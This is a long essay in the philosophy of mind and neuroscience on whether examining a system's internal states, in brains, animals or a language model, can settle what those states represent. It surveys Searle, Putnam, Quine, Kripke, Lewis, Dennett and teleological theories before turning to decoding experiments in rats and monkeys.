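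Kirk Ludwig accepts the connection principle but thinks Searle's argument for it fails. *A Dilemma for Searle's Argument for the Connection Principle* (1993) distinguishes two readings of Searle's claim that neurons aren't enough to give a sleeper's belief its aspectual shape. Searle might mean that a description of the neurons doesn't logically entail the aspectual shape. That may be true, but the neurons could still cause it, just as Searle thinks they cause conscious thoughts, and then there is no need to bring in consciousness. Or he might mean that the neurons aren't enough to cause it. If he means they are never enough, he contradicts his own view of the brain. If he means they fall short only when a state is unconscious, he assumes what he was trying to prove.

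Searle seems to have no easy answer to this objection. To avoid dualism, he had to hold that neural activity is causally sufficient for mental states, which is also why the brain-o-scope might work. Since he accepts this for a thirsty person who is awake, he needs a separate reason to deny it for one who is asleep. Schröder raises a related doubt about the proposed remedy, arguing that being potentially conscious doesn't preserve a state's aspectual shape the way being conscious does.

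Dennett questions whether aspectual shape needs consciousness. As far as he can see, it is what other philosophers call the description under which someone thinks of a thing, and Searle gives no good reason why a description can't be unconscious. A brain might keep separate entries for "water" and "H2O", one connected to thirst and the other to school chemistry, and an observer could look for both. *Searle and the "deep unconscious"* also separates content from consciousness. It uses philosopher Ruth Millikan's theory of proper functions, which holds that intentionality depends on what a state is for.

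Dennett also applies the principle to a spider. A neuroscientist might identify one state of its nervous system as representing where the fly is in the web, and another as representing the best route to it. Searle thinks a creature is either conscious or not, and says he has no idea whether fleas or snails are. On his view, whether the spider's states represent anything depends on whether it is conscious, even if their effects are the same either way. The neuroscientist could trace every connection and predict every step the spider takes without knowing whether those states are representations. Searle could accept this consequence, but it would demand a lot of researchers. Those who think they have found a map in a rat's brain would first have to establish that rats are conscious.

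### Zombies

Philosophers use "zombie" for an imaginary creature that behaves like a person but has no consciousness. Searle credits Block with the objection that zombies with beliefs and desires seem possible, yet the connection principle rules them out. Searle answers that they aren't possible. He imagines that engineers build a zombie that seeks water, and he asks what makes it seek water under the aspect "water" and not "H2O". The engineers could program it to say that it wants water but doesn't want any H2O, but that only raises the question of what it means by those words. Searle borrows W. V. O. Quine's argument that incompatible translations can fit everything a speaker says and does. He concludes that there is no fact about which aspect the zombie has in mind, so it has no aspectual shape and therefore no intentionality. In his view, people's mental states do have aspectual shape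 because people are conscious.

This reply relies on the earlier steps more than it seems to. Searle discusses what the zombie says and does, but an engineer could also open it up and look for separate states connected with "water" and "H2O". Searle has already denied that anything found there could settle the matter. Anyone who doubted his denial about brains will also doubt it about zombies, and will want to know how consciousness can settle the matter if mechanism can't.

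Fodor and Lepore think cognitive scientists can ignore zombies, because the unconscious states they study belong to creatures that are sometimes conscious. That defence isn't available for a language model, which may never be conscious. If Olmo is never conscious, then on Searle's view none of its activations really means that the dog is asleep on the porch. A researcher could read "the dog is asleep" from them and correctly predict what Olmo will write next. Searle could accept the prediction, but he would treat the reading as a metaphor, like the description of water trying to get downhill.

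### The Chinese room

Searle's best-known argument, which is older and doesn't mention neurons, appears in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). It concerns programs that Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, which arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. A person asked whether the man ate the hamburger would say no, although the story doesn't mention this, and programs like Schank's could do the same. Searle disputes the claim, made by enthusiasts, that such a program literally understood the story.

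Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which Chinese symbols to hand out in response to the ones he receives, and he recognises the symbols only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch a story, another questions, and the symbols he hands back answers. He gets so good at following the rules that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He also answers English questions about English stories equally well, although he understands only the English. Since he does everything a computer running these rules as a program would do, Searle concludes that running a program is never enough by itself for understanding.

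The most common reply is that Searle is only one part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rules and the paper, understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. This isn't conclusive, because something can be true of part of a person without being true of the person, and because Searle's own hypnotised man had an intention he knew nothing about. But the reply doesn't prove that the system understands Chinese either, and Searle complains that its defenders insist on this without argument.

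The argument has less bearing on inspection than people might expect. It shows why good answers may be poor evidence of understanding, but someone who looked into the room would learn that a man is matching shapes he can't read, which the answers don't reveal. An inspector who read Chinese could also work out which symbols have to do with hamburgers. Searle would say that the inspector is supplying this meaning, since the man knows only that one squiggle follows another. Searle accepts that machines can think. He regards the brain as a machine, and thinks another machine could have a mind if it had the same causal powers as a brain.

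### The wall and the rock

In the Chinese room argument, Searle accepts that a computer manipulates symbols and questions only whether it understands them. In chapter 9 of the 1992 book, he argues that even the symbols depend on an observer. If everybody died, a bathtub would keep its mass, but it would no longer be a bathtub, because being one depends on how people use it. Similarly, he thinks the voltages in a computer's circuits count as 0s and 1s only because someone treats them that way.

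Searle's example is the wall behind him. He says that on the standard definition of computation, the wall is running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. The example is famous, but Searle put little weight on it. He thought a stricter definition, requiring the right causal relations between a program's states, would probably exclude walls, but he still held that a physical system computes only relative to an observer who interprets it that way.

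Hilary Putnam had published a more detailed argument of this sort in 1988, which *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out and criticises. A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. One simple automaton alternates between states A and B. Between 12:00 and 12:07, a rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because its surroundings keep affecting it slightly. We can therefore label all its states in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes A, and the rest B. Under these labels, the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, just as the automaton would. The same method works for any automaton that takes no input, so Putnam concluded that every ordinary object implements every such automaton.

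Chalmers replies that the rock went through this sequence only once, under the conditions at the time. A real implementation must also make the right transitions under other conditions, and it needs physical counterparts for states that never came up. He then shows that an object with a reliable clock and a dial that stays where it is set can meet these requirements fairly easily. He concludes that automata without input are too simple to describe a mind. If the automaton takes input and has many parts that can vary separately, each part of the physical system has to affect the others in the right way, whatever the input. Very few objects will do that for a complicated automaton.

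Others have tried to rule out the rock by restricting how an observer may assign its physical states to the automaton's states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* describes Jack Copeland's objection that Putnam chooses the computation first and then divides up the rock's states to fit it, so the observer does all the computing. It also describes a 2024 proposal by Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini that knowing a system's exact physical state should tell you no more about the rest of the computation than knowing its computational state does. A rock warming in the sun fails this test because its temperature reveals how far through the sequence it is.

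The same problem can affect anyone who reads a network's activations. An observer who is free to group the activations in any way after seeing the results could find almost any message in them. To avoid this, the observer must fix the grouping in advance and check that it still works on new inputs. The problem is much less serious for Olmo than for the rock, because anyone can give Olmo a different sentence, or change one number partway through its computation, and see what follows. Its causal structure doesn't depend on the observer. Searle could agree, since he allows that scientists might discover a pattern in his brain that matches the workings of a text editor, and denies only that the match would mean his brain was running one.

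Chalmers's conditions describe how the parts of a system affect one another, but not what the parts stand for. Two observers could agree on every causal link in Olmo and still disagree about whether one of its states means "water" or "H2O".

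## Whether the internal facts settle what is represented

When observers disagree about what a state represents, they may be missing facts they could collect about the system's surroundings or past. Some philosophers think that no facts would settle the matter.

### Water on Twin Earth

In 1975 the American philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its lakes is a different compound, abbreviated XYZ. It looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst. Putnam set the story in 1750, before anyone on either planet knew enough chemistry to tell the two liquids apart. A man on Earth and his double on Twin Earth both say "water", and their brains are in the same state, except that one contains H2O where the other contains XYZ. Putnam held that the Earth man's word refers to H2O and his double's refers to XYZ. Chalmers extends this to beliefs,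 saying that the Earth man believes there is water in the ocean and his double doesn't share that belief, although he would express his own in the same words.

Unlike Searle's puzzle about aspectual shape, in which people can think of one substance in two ways, Putnam's involves two substances that people think of in the same way. An observer couldn't tell what each man's word refers to from internal facts alone, but could by also sampling the nearest lake or learning where each man grew up. The men themselves couldn't tell, and each would sincerely say that he meant water, so asking them would add nothing to a brain scan.

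Ludwig Wittgenstein had earlier made a similar point about people in the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), remarking that God, looking into our minds, could not have seen there whom we were speaking of. Suppose somebody says "he owes me money" and pictures a man's face. If the man has an identical twin, the picture fits both brothers equally well, however sharp it is. The statement is about one of them because of who borrowed the money, and perhaps because of what led up to the conversation. So Wittgenstein's point, too, only rules out identifying the man from what is in the speaker's mind. Someone who had followed the speaker around for a month would usually know which brother he meant.

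### Rabbits and sums

W. V. O. Quine makes a more ambitious argument in *Word and Object* (1960). He imagines a linguist living among people whose language no outsider knows. A rabbit runs past, and somebody says "gavagai". The obvious translation is "rabbit", but "undetached rabbit parts" and "brief stage in the life of a rabbit" also fit, because all three are present whenever a rabbit is, and anyone who points at one points at the others. Asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one doesn't settle the question, because the linguist must first translate the local word for "same", and a linguist who prefers rabbit parts can translate it as "belongs to the same rabbit as". A change in one translation can always make up for a change in another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes the result as a claim that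 there can never be one uniquely correct way of determining what people mean and believe.

Quine meant this to hold however much the linguist knows. He thought that rival translations could fit every physical fact, down to the elementary particles, and that no fact would then make one right and the other wrong. If so, studying the speaker's brain, surroundings or history wouldn't help. However, the story shows only that rival translations can fit what people say and do. Quine extended the conclusion to the brain because he thought that meaning consists only of dispositions to use words, and someone who expects brains to be informative needn't accept that.

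An observer might find a state in the speaker's brain that stays active while a rabbit passes behind a bush and comes out on the other side. That would be evidence that the speaker represents a lasting animal rather than a momentary stage of one. A follower of Quine could still say the state tracks a series of stages of the same rabbit. But the two readings are then so close that it's hard to see what an observer would lose by choosing one over the other.

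Saul Kripke raised a harder problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He asks what makes it true that somebody means addition by "plus". Suppose a person who has never added a number as large as 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" they have always meant another function, "quus". x quus y equals x + y when both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise, so if the person meant quus, they should have answered 5. Every sum they had done before fits both functions. They might protest that they learned a rule, such as counting out two heaps of marbles and then counting the combined heap, but the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way.

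Kripke gives two reasons why being disposed to answer 125 when asked for 68 + 57 doesn't establish that a person means addition. First, people's dispositions are finite, since some numbers are too long for anyone to take in before they die. Second, people are disposed to make mistakes. Someone who regularly forgets to carry a digit still means addition, so what a person would answer doesn't determine what they should answer, given what they mean.

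Inspecting the system's internals looks more promising here than it did with rabbits. An engineer could examine an adding machine and see that nothing in it changes at 57. *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* (Heemskerk, 2025) describes a similar reply by the philosopher Karen Neander to a puzzle about colour. Something is "grue" if it is green and seen before 2040, or blue and seen after 2040. To detect grue, a system would need a green detector, a blue detector and a clock to switch between them, so a system without a clock isn't detecting grue.

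This rules out the original quus, but the sceptic can choose a function that departs from addition only beyond the machine's range. A simple circuit that adds numbers in eight binary digits can hold totals up to 255. Given 200 and 100, it drops the digit that doesn't fit and produces 44. The circuit is the same whether it has added wrongly or has correctly done arithmetic that starts again at 256, as hours start again after 12. Kripke thought that the answer for a machine depends on what its designer intended, but then the machine's content comes from the designer's mind.

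If Kripke's argument works, a person's internals, behaviour and entire history cannot reveal what that person means. Even God, he says, could not look into the person's mind and find a fact that settles it. Kripke's own solution appeals to the person's community, whose members check one another's sums. He thinks this entitles people to say that someone means addition, even though no fact about that person makes it true.

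### Solving for Karl

In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), David Lewis imagines an interpreter who has more facts about a man called Karl than these sceptics' opponents usually ask for. The interpreter knows every particle in Karl's body, his whole physical history, what he would do in other circumstances, and what light, sound and chemicals he absorbs. Twin Earth is no obstacle, because the interpreter knows that Karl drinks H2O. The solution has to state Karl's beliefs and desires both in Karl's language and in ours.

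Lewis asks how the physical facts determine what Karl believes, wants and means, not how anyone could work this out in practice. He assumes that two physically identical Karls would have the same beliefs. If two interpretations fit one Karl equally well, they fit the other equally well too, and neither is uniquely correct. This leaves room for some of Quine's indeterminacy, but Lewis thinks a good interpretation has to meet six conditions, which rule out most candidates.

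One condition is charity. The interpreter should credit Karl with the beliefs he should hold given his evidence, including mistakes anyone might have made in his place. Another condition is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. If his arm goes up, they should make raising it sensible.

The other four conditions concern language. Karl and the people he talks to mostly try to be truthful, so if "Ionlay!" means that a lion is present, Karl should want to avoid saying it when there isn't one. A finite, preferably simple set of rules should generate the meanings of his sentences. His beliefs should normally show up in what he could be brought to say. And they should be the same beliefs whether the interpreter states them in Karl's language or in ours.

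Lewis was responding to Donald Davidson, who had posed a narrower problem in 1973. Davidson's interpreter starts with the sentences Karl holds true, in Karl's own language, and has to work out both what they mean and what Karl believes. Each answer depends on the other. If Karl points at a horse and says "cow", he may have mistaken the animal or may use the word differently. Davidson chooses between such explanations by applying a principle of charity, which assumes that speakers are right about most things.

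Lewis's interpreter has a complete description of Karl's brain, but Lewis's conditions mostly concern what reaches Karl's senses and what Karl then does. None of them mentions neurons, because Lewis excludes scientific findings that go beyond common sense. He thinks common sense defines what beliefs and desires are.

This makes the method much weaker for a creature that doesn't speak, because the four conditions on language don't apply to it. A rat that turns left in a maze may want food and believe that it's on the left, or it may want to avoid another rat and believe that the other rat is on the right. More observation will exclude some of these combinations, but charity may not be a reliable way to choose among the rest, since it's unclear what a person would believe in a rat's place. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, later wrote that he had stated the problem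 too individualistically, because Karl belongs to a kind of creature and is not a unique being. That helps with rats, because there are many of them, but it's less clear which other systems belong to the same kind as a language model.

### Reading an art critic's brain

Daniel Dennett asked whether examining a person's brain could settle what they believe when their behaviour doesn't. In *Brain Writing and Mind Reading* (1975, reprinted in *Brainstorms*), he imagines Sam, a reputable art critic who praises, buys and promotes his son's mediocre paintings. Sam may know that the paintings are bad and be helping his son out of loyalty, or love may have blinded him to their faults. If he is being loyal, he will never admit that he thinks they are bad, so his testimony will be the same in both cases.

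A brain scientist might try to get around this by matching Sam's brain states with beliefs he obviously has. Once the scientist had worked out how the two correspond, they could then read Sam's belief about the paintings from his brain. This is the anatomist's dictionary again, except that it must also work for entries nobody has checked.

Dennett illustrates the requirement with a row of nine light bulbs, which can be on or off in 512 patterns. Someone could use them to transmit the numbers from 0 to 511 in binary, and an observer who worked out the code could then read patterns they had never seen. But the sender could also pair the patterns with the numbers at random. The bulbs would carry just as much information, yet an observer who had learned 500 of the pairs still couldn't predict the rest. The brain may use some codes of that kind. If it stores beliefs in one, a scientist can't use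 Sam's known beliefs to work out his hidden one.

Dennett's other conditions for "brain writing" include physical differences that instruments can detect, and sentences that are mostly consistent and fit what is known of the person's life. Something in the brain must also use the writing. He cites a code in locusts that carries accurate information about wing position. When experimenters replaced the signal with random input, the locusts flew just as well. The locust apparently makes no use of the code, even though a scientist can read wing position from it.

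Dennett thinks that anyone who could read brain writing should be able to write some. He imagines a scientist who tries to make a man called Tom believe that he has an older brother in Cleveland by rewiring his brain. When a friend asks Tom if he has any siblings, he mentions the brother, and the friend asks for the brother's name. Tom may be astonished at what he has said and take it back. Or he may say that he doesn't know the name and insist that he is an only child with an older brother in Cleveland. He hasn't acquired an ordinary belief in either case. For that, he would also need beliefs about his parents, his childhood and much else, so the scientist can't find or insert the belief about the brother in isolation.

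Storage is another difficulty. People know that salt isn't green, that a grain of it is smaller than an elephant, and endless other facts like these. The brain has no room to store them all as sentences, so it must store some and work out the rest when needed. But working out the rest requires knowledge of what follows from what. If the brain stored that knowledge as sentences too, it would need another mechanism to use them. At least some of a person's knowledge must therefore lie in how the brain operates, and inspecting the brain would not reveal it as stored sentences.

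Dennett ends by doubting that Sam definitely has one belief or the other. Even if a scientist could read Sam's last thought and found it was that he had fathered a great artist, Sam might have been deceiving himself. Dennett asks why we should be sure the two hypotheses differ if both explain everything Sam does.

His arguments don't quite support this doubt. They make it unlikely that the brain stores all beliefs as sentences, but he says he has no proof that brain writing is impossible, and Sam's brain might record his opinion of a picture in another form. Suppose a scientist used reviews that Sam had no reason to fake to find a pattern of brain activity that accompanies his low opinion of other people's paintings. If the pattern also appeared when he looked at his son's work, that would suggest that he knows the paintings are bad. If it appeared only when somebody covered the signature,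 it would be more likely that love had biased his judgment. Neither result would be conclusive, but both would be evidence that Sam's biography and testimony don't provide. The scientist would still need Sam's honest opinions of other paintings to identify the pattern.

### What a frog's state represents

Philosophers have developed general theories of what gives a state its content, and an inspector can use them to interpret a system that gives no testimony, such as a frog. But philosophers disagree about what a frog represents when it snaps at small dark moving things, which in its pond are usually insects. Suppose a child flicks a lead pellet past the frog, and the frog catches and swallows it. The inspector has to decide what the frog's state represented and whether that representation was mistaken.

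The simplest way to determine what a state represents is to find out what causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that this makes error impossible, because anything that causes the state becomes part of its content. If a pellet triggered the state that a frog uses to catch flies, the state would represent pellets too. Similarly, in Fodor's example, if a horse seen in poor light made someone think "cow", that thought would also represent horses seen in poor light.

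Fred Dretske proposed a stricter relation in 1981, on which a state R indicates a condition C only if, given the background circumstances, the probability of C when R occurs is one. A ringing doorbell indicates that somebody is at the door as long as only people ring doorbells, but not if squirrels start ringing them too. Likewise, the frog's state may indicate insects in a pond where nothing else small and dark moves, and stop indicating them when the child arrives. The definition still leaves no room for error, because a state can't indicate something that isn't there.

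Dretske therefore added in 1986 that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. The inspector then has to find out what the state indicated when evolution or learning gave it that function. A later false alarm can then be a failure to perform the function.

However, the same history often supports several answers about what a state represents. Dretske's example is an ocean bacterium whose tiny internal magnets steer it down towards sediment with little oxygen. Someone could lead it upwards to its death with a bar magnet. The bacterium would then have made a mistake if its magnets represent oxygen-free conditions, but not if they represent the direction of the local magnetic field. In the frog's case, the candidates include an insect, a moving dot and a pattern of light on the retina. For a while, Dretske held that only creatures that can keep learning new signs of the same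 thing have definite content, because no fixed list of signs could then be what their internal states represent. Barry Loewer pointed out that learning stops at death, so the signs a creature responds to over its lifetime still form a complete list.

**Biological function.** Other theories rely more heavily on function, which most of them define as the effect that explains why evolution favoured a trait. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* gives the example of salivary glands, whose main function is to secrete saliva because animals with such glands did better as a result of secreting it.

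Ruth Millikan argues that an inspector should look at whatever uses the state, which in the frog is the system that catches prey. That system helped ancestral frogs survive only when there was food where they snapped, so she concludes that the state represents frog food and misrepresents the pellet. This holds even if frogs have always missed often, because the state only had to coincide with food often enough to be worth having. Critics reply that snapping also didn't help ancestral frogs when the fly was infected or a crow was nearby, yet nobody wants to say that the frog represents uninfected food in the absence of crows.

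Paul Pietroski invented a species called the kimu to show how strange the results of Millikan's theory can be. A mutation gives some kimu a brain state that occurs when they see red. They enjoy it so much that they climb a hill every morning to see the sunrise or some red flowers. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and so the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the state represents the absence of snorf. Pietroski thinks the kimu may know nothing of snorf, and points out that they would eagerly walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts the result. An inspector who follows her theory may therefore have to study an animal's predators to learn what a state in its visual system represents.

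Neander looks instead at how the state comes about, and asks which features the visual system evolved to respond to. Her answer for the frog is something small, dark and moving. The pellet is all of these, so the frog saw it correctly, even though it wasn't food. The frog would be wrong if damaged cells fired when nothing was there. Neander's case rests partly on the science of vision, in which an animal has to represent an object's visible features before it can represent anything invisible, such as whether the object is nutritious. Her answer seems right if the aim is to explain how frogs see. Millikan's is more useful for explaining why frogs have the mechanism, and perhaps the state has both contents.

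Theories based on history have a problem with Swampman, a character Davidson invented in 1987. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact physical copy of a man. Swampman has no ancestors and has learned nothing, so on these theories his states have no functions of this sort and represent nothing, even though an inspector would find his brain identical to the man's. Landau and Keren describe a milder view from Nicholas Shea, who accepts that Swampman has no settled content at first but thinks Swampman would acquire some as he interacted with his surroundings and learned from the results.

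If learning can do this, so might the training of a neural network. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue addressed to AI researchers, concludes that they should study what training optimised an internal state to do, as well as when the state is active. It also raises a difficulty for language models. Training rewards them for predicting the next token, and "the earth is flat" may be an excellent prediction of how a text continues, in which case the model has made no mistake by that standard. To show a mistake, a researcher would need evidence that training shaped some state to track the earth itself as well as what people write about it.

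**Use.** An inspector can also look at a state's effects. On use-based theories, a state represents something if it drives behaviour or reasoning appropriate to that thing. The frog's state makes it aim, snap and swallow, which suggests that the content is food, or perhaps just "snap at this". It is hard to be more precise because the frog does so little with the state. A person who thinks there is a fly in the room can conclude that it has wings, may land on the butter and got in through a window somebody left open, but the frog presumably draws none of these conclusions.

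A reader who commented on the dialogue suggested a test for error that fits this approach. Someone who takes a cow for a horse at night is wrong if they confidently expect to see a horse when they switch on a torch. The inspector could check whether the frog's brain prepares for the taste or feel of an insect and reacts when neither arrives. If it does, taking the pellet was a mistake by the frog's own standards. An advantage of this test is that the inspector doesn't need to know the frog's history. But if the brain prepares for nothing, the test gives no answer.

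Chalmers notes that causes and correlations work well for perception but poorly for abstract concepts such as democracy. He notes that looking at how a system uses a state works better for these, but often leaves several interpretations open. Philosophers increasingly combine the two approaches, as Jacqueline Harding does in her criteria for neural networks, which also require that a state be able to misrepresent.

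**Structural correspondence.** Other theories rely on the kind of orderly correspondence that Leibniz called expression. In the frog's brain, for example, neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field. An inspector can use this correspondence to work out where the frog takes its target to be. It also allows for clear errors. When the neurobiologist Roger Sperry surgically turned frogs' eyes upside down in the 1940s, the frogs aimed in the opposite direction from the lure. But the layout of the cells is the same whether the target is a fly or a pellet, so it doesn't settle what the frog takes the target to be.

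Correspondences are also easy to find, as Putnam's rock example showed, so the inspector needs a way to choose the ones that matter. Shea does this by combining several of the other theories. He first identifies the tasks that evolution, learning or design has shaped the system to perform, then looks for the correlations or correspondences that explain how it succeeds at them. If a frog's task is to get fed, its internal state plausibly represents that something edible is in a particular place, in which case the frog is mistaken when it treats the pellet as food.

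These theories disagree about the pellet even though they start from the same frog and the same recordings. Recording from more neurons wouldn't settle this, because they disagree mostly about which facts should count. But they agree closely enough that an inspector could reasonably report that the state concerns a small moving object, probably as food, at a certain place. None of them requires the frog to be able to say what it saw. If one of these theories is right, a creature without language can have states with content, and an outsider can find out at least roughly what that content is.

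### Adding the environment or doing without it

To follow most of these instructions, the inspector has to look outside the system, at ponds, ancestors or training data. Chalmers considers whether this is a serious problem for his proposal to keep a running record of an AI system's beliefs and goals. His first reply is to add the relevant facts about the environment to the data. He admits that it may be hard to say in advance which facts are relevant, and that some may be unknown.

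The interpreter could also settle for narrow content, which depends only on what is inside the system. The man on Earth and his double on Twin Earth differ in what their words refer to, but both think that something like "the clear liquid around here" fills the ocean. An observer who knows this can predict that each will go to the tap when he is thirsty. Chalmers thinks narrow content may be enough for many purposes in interpreting AI. As a compromise, he suggests using facts about the environment where they are available and narrow content otherwise.

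Narrow content, which is fixed by internal facts alone, has serious defenders. In *Lewis on Intentionality*, Stalnaker calls Lewis's approach the most explicit and well-developed internalist strategy he knows of, though he leaves open whether it succeeds. But most supporters of teleological theories think two internally identical creatures can differ in what their states refer to. An inspector who records only narrow content will therefore miss what Millikan would call the content of the frog's state.

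Narrow content was also designed for cases like Twin Earth, and it helps less with the other arguments. Both readings of the eight-digit adding circuit depend only on its internals, so removing the environment from the content doesn't determine which is correct. The same is true of the two readings of "plus" if the functions differ only for numbers that nobody can reach.

For a language model, it's unclear what the relevant environment would be. Olmo has never touched water, but it has processed a lot of text by people who have. Chalmers thinks language models arguably inherit the meanings of the words they are trained on. If so, the relevant facts about Olmo's surroundings are facts about the people who wrote its training text, and the inspector can assume that Olmo's word "water" refers to the same liquid as theirs. That would settle what the word refers to, but the inspector would still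 have to find out which internal states correspond to the word.

### Content as a gloss

The philosopher Frances Egan doubts that there is any content for an inspector to find beyond what scientists find it convenient to say. In her view, a theory of how the brain does something is complete once it describes the mathematical function a mechanism computes, the structures and steps it uses to do so, and the features of the normal environment that reliably go along with the mechanism's states. Calling a state a representation of a face adds a "gloss" that helps readers see how the theory bears on the ability they wanted to understand.

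Egan takes one example from David Marr's theory of vision, in which edge detectors apply a mathematical filter that sharpens gradual changes in brightness. She argues that the same mechanism would compute the same function in a different environment, where scientists might say that it represented something else. Since the content can change without any change in the system, it can't explain how the system works. Scientists also have a choice of contents. A state that correlates with faces also correlates with face-like shapes and with two dots above a curved line, and Egan thinks scientists choose "face" because it suits their interests.

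Heemskerk accepts that content must meet two conditions to be part of an explanation. Scientists must use it to tell one kind of state from another, and something other than their convenience must determine it. Heemskerk argues that both are met in a 2017 study of macaques by Le Chang and Doris Tsao. Chang and Tsao described each face with 50 numbers. Half captured its shape, such as the position of the hairline and eyes, and half captured other aspects of its appearance, such as skin texture. They then recorded how individual cells responded to many faces.

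All the cells seemed to do the same calculation, multiplying each of the 50 numbers by a weight and adding up the results. But some cells gave weight mainly to shape and others mainly to appearance. Heemskerk concludes that Chang and Tsao distinguished the two kinds of cell by what they represent, since the mathematics was the same. Egan could answer that different weights give different functions. Heemskerk responds that no mathematical principle explains why the weights have the values they do. The weights describe how a cell responds to the shape or appearance of a face, and without that information they would just be lists of numbers.

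This is a good reply, but it may not be enough. Egan's complete theory already includes reliable connections between internal states and the environment, and a cell's connection with face shape looks like one. Heemskerk answers that such connections are far too common to be content. For example, faces usually come with hands, but hands play no part in recognising a face. Heemskerk narrows the choice by considering what the system can detect and what the rest of the brain can extract from the signal. If a cell fires 50 times a second for green and 100 for blue, but the cells it connects to treat any rate above 50 as 50, a scientist could read the colour from the first cell, but the animal couldn't use the difference. The difference therefore isn't part of what the cell represents to the animal.

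Applying this test takes more evidence than Chang and Tsao had. They showed that researchers could reconstruct a face from the activity of about 200 cells, and suggested that the brain reads the cells in a similar way. Heemskerk says this suggestion still needs testing. Heemskerk also concedes to Egan that "face" is only a gloss in this study, because Chang and Tsao never defined it precisely. The content Heemskerk defends is a measured combination of features, such as the hairline, the width of the face and the height of the eyes all varying together. A monkey couldn't report seeing such a combination, and a person looking at the same face probably wouldn't think to mention it.

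## Evidence from brains: decoding animals and people who do not report

A rat can't say where it is, but researchers can often work this out from activity in its hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation. In the 1970s, neuroscientists discovered that the hippocampus contains place cells, each of which fires mainly when the animal is in a particular spot. Bechtel (2016) describes how this discovery led them to other cells that carry spatial information, including head-direction cells and boundary cells.

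To build a decoder, researchers film a rat running while electrodes record its place cells, and calculate how often each cell fires at each location. Suppose cell A averages 20 spikes a second at the left end of a track and 2 at the right end, and cell B does the opposite. In one tenth of a second, A fires twice and B doesn't fire at all. If the cells fire independently and at random around these averages, that result is 100 times more likely if the rat is at the left end than if it is at the right. With dozens of cells, researchers can use the same calculation to track a rat around a whole arena.

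The labels for this decoder come from the camera, so it needs nothing like testimony. But the researchers had to decide to look for location. A cell that responded to a smell in one corner would look like a place cell until the researchers moved the source of the smell.

The decoder is more useful when the rat is still, since during a run it adds little to what the camera already shows. In 1994 Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton reported that place cells that had fired together while a rat explored tended to fire together again when it slept. Later experiments found whole sequences, which neuroscientists call replay, in which the cells fired in the same order as during a run but many times faster. In 2013 Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster reported similar sequences in awake rats that had to return to a remembered food site in an open arena. Just before a rat set off, the decoded sequence tended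 to follow the path it was about to take.

Researchers can check that reading against the rat's actual path, but they have no such check for a sequence during sleep. Even a perfectly decoded sequence doesn't show whether the rat is remembering a route, planning one or doing neither. Chalmers raised the same difficulty about finding a proposition in a system without knowing whether the system believes it. In 2012, Shantanu Jadhav and colleagues cut short the bursts of activity in which replay occurs in rats learning a maze, and the rats did worse on the turns that depended on remembering where they had just been. This shows that the bursts affect performance, but it fits both memory and planning.

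Place cells can also misrepresent where the rat is. If an experimenter rotates the landmarks around an arena while the rat is away, the locations where the cells fire usually rotate with the landmarks. Bechtel argues that neuroscientists who describe these cells as representing places are committed to that description, and are not just adding what Egan would call a gloss. Egan could answer that scientists can be committed to a gloss too, but the description seems to add something to the explanation, because it lets them say when the rat is lost.

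### Changing a monkey's judgement

Neuroscientists can't directly observe what an animal thinks it has seen, so they usually train it to respond to what it sees. They can then test whether changing its brain activity changes the response. The best-known case concerns area MT, a region of the primate visual system and one of the main examples in *Neural Representations Observed* (Thomson and Piccinini, 2018). Almost all its neurons respond to movement, each most strongly to movement in a certain direction. Neurons that respond most to similar directions sit together in columns, so a small current through one electrode mostly affects neurons tuned to the same direction.

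Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome used this in 1990. Their monkeys watched a display in which some dots drifted one way while the rest moved at random, and signalled the direction of drift by looking at one of two targets. The researchers first recorded from a spot in MT to find which direction its neurons preferred. On some trials they then stimulated that spot while the monkey watched the dots. This made the monkeys more likely to choose the direction those neurons preferred.

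The researchers knew how the dots were moving, so they could label the neurons without the monkey's help. They needed its trained response only to find out whether the activity affected its behaviour. Thomson and Piccinini cite another experiment that makes it less likely that the current simply pushed the monkey's eyes towards one target. In that experiment, chemically inactivating MT badly impaired judgements about motion but not other visual judgements. It is harder to tell whether the stimulated monkeys saw more motion or only leaned towards one answer. A person in the same experiment could say which, as patients do when doctors stimulate the face area.

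Experimenters can't always label brain activity by what they display. In binocular rivalry, each eye sees a different picture, such as a house and a face, and most people see the two alternate instead of blending. The display never changes, so researchers usually ask people which picture they see or train monkeys to signal it. Thomson and Piccinini report that activity in the visual cortex of both species follows the picture the subject perceives. They add that the alternation continues in the primary visual cortex under anaesthesia, and they reject any view on which representation requires consciousness. Searle would reply that activity in an anaesthetised animal has no content unless it could become conscious.

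Experimenters can sometimes distinguish between two interpretations of the same brain activity by redesigning the task. In one memory test, a monkey sees a brief flash, waits through a delay, and gets a reward for moving its eyes to where the flash was. Many cells in its prefrontal cortex keep firing throughout the delay, and which cells fire depends on where the flash appeared. This firing might store a memory of the flash or prepare the eye movement, and the basic test can't distinguish these because both involve the same location. Researchers have therefore designed versions in which the monkey has to look somewhere other than where the flash appeared.

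### Turning brain scans into sentences

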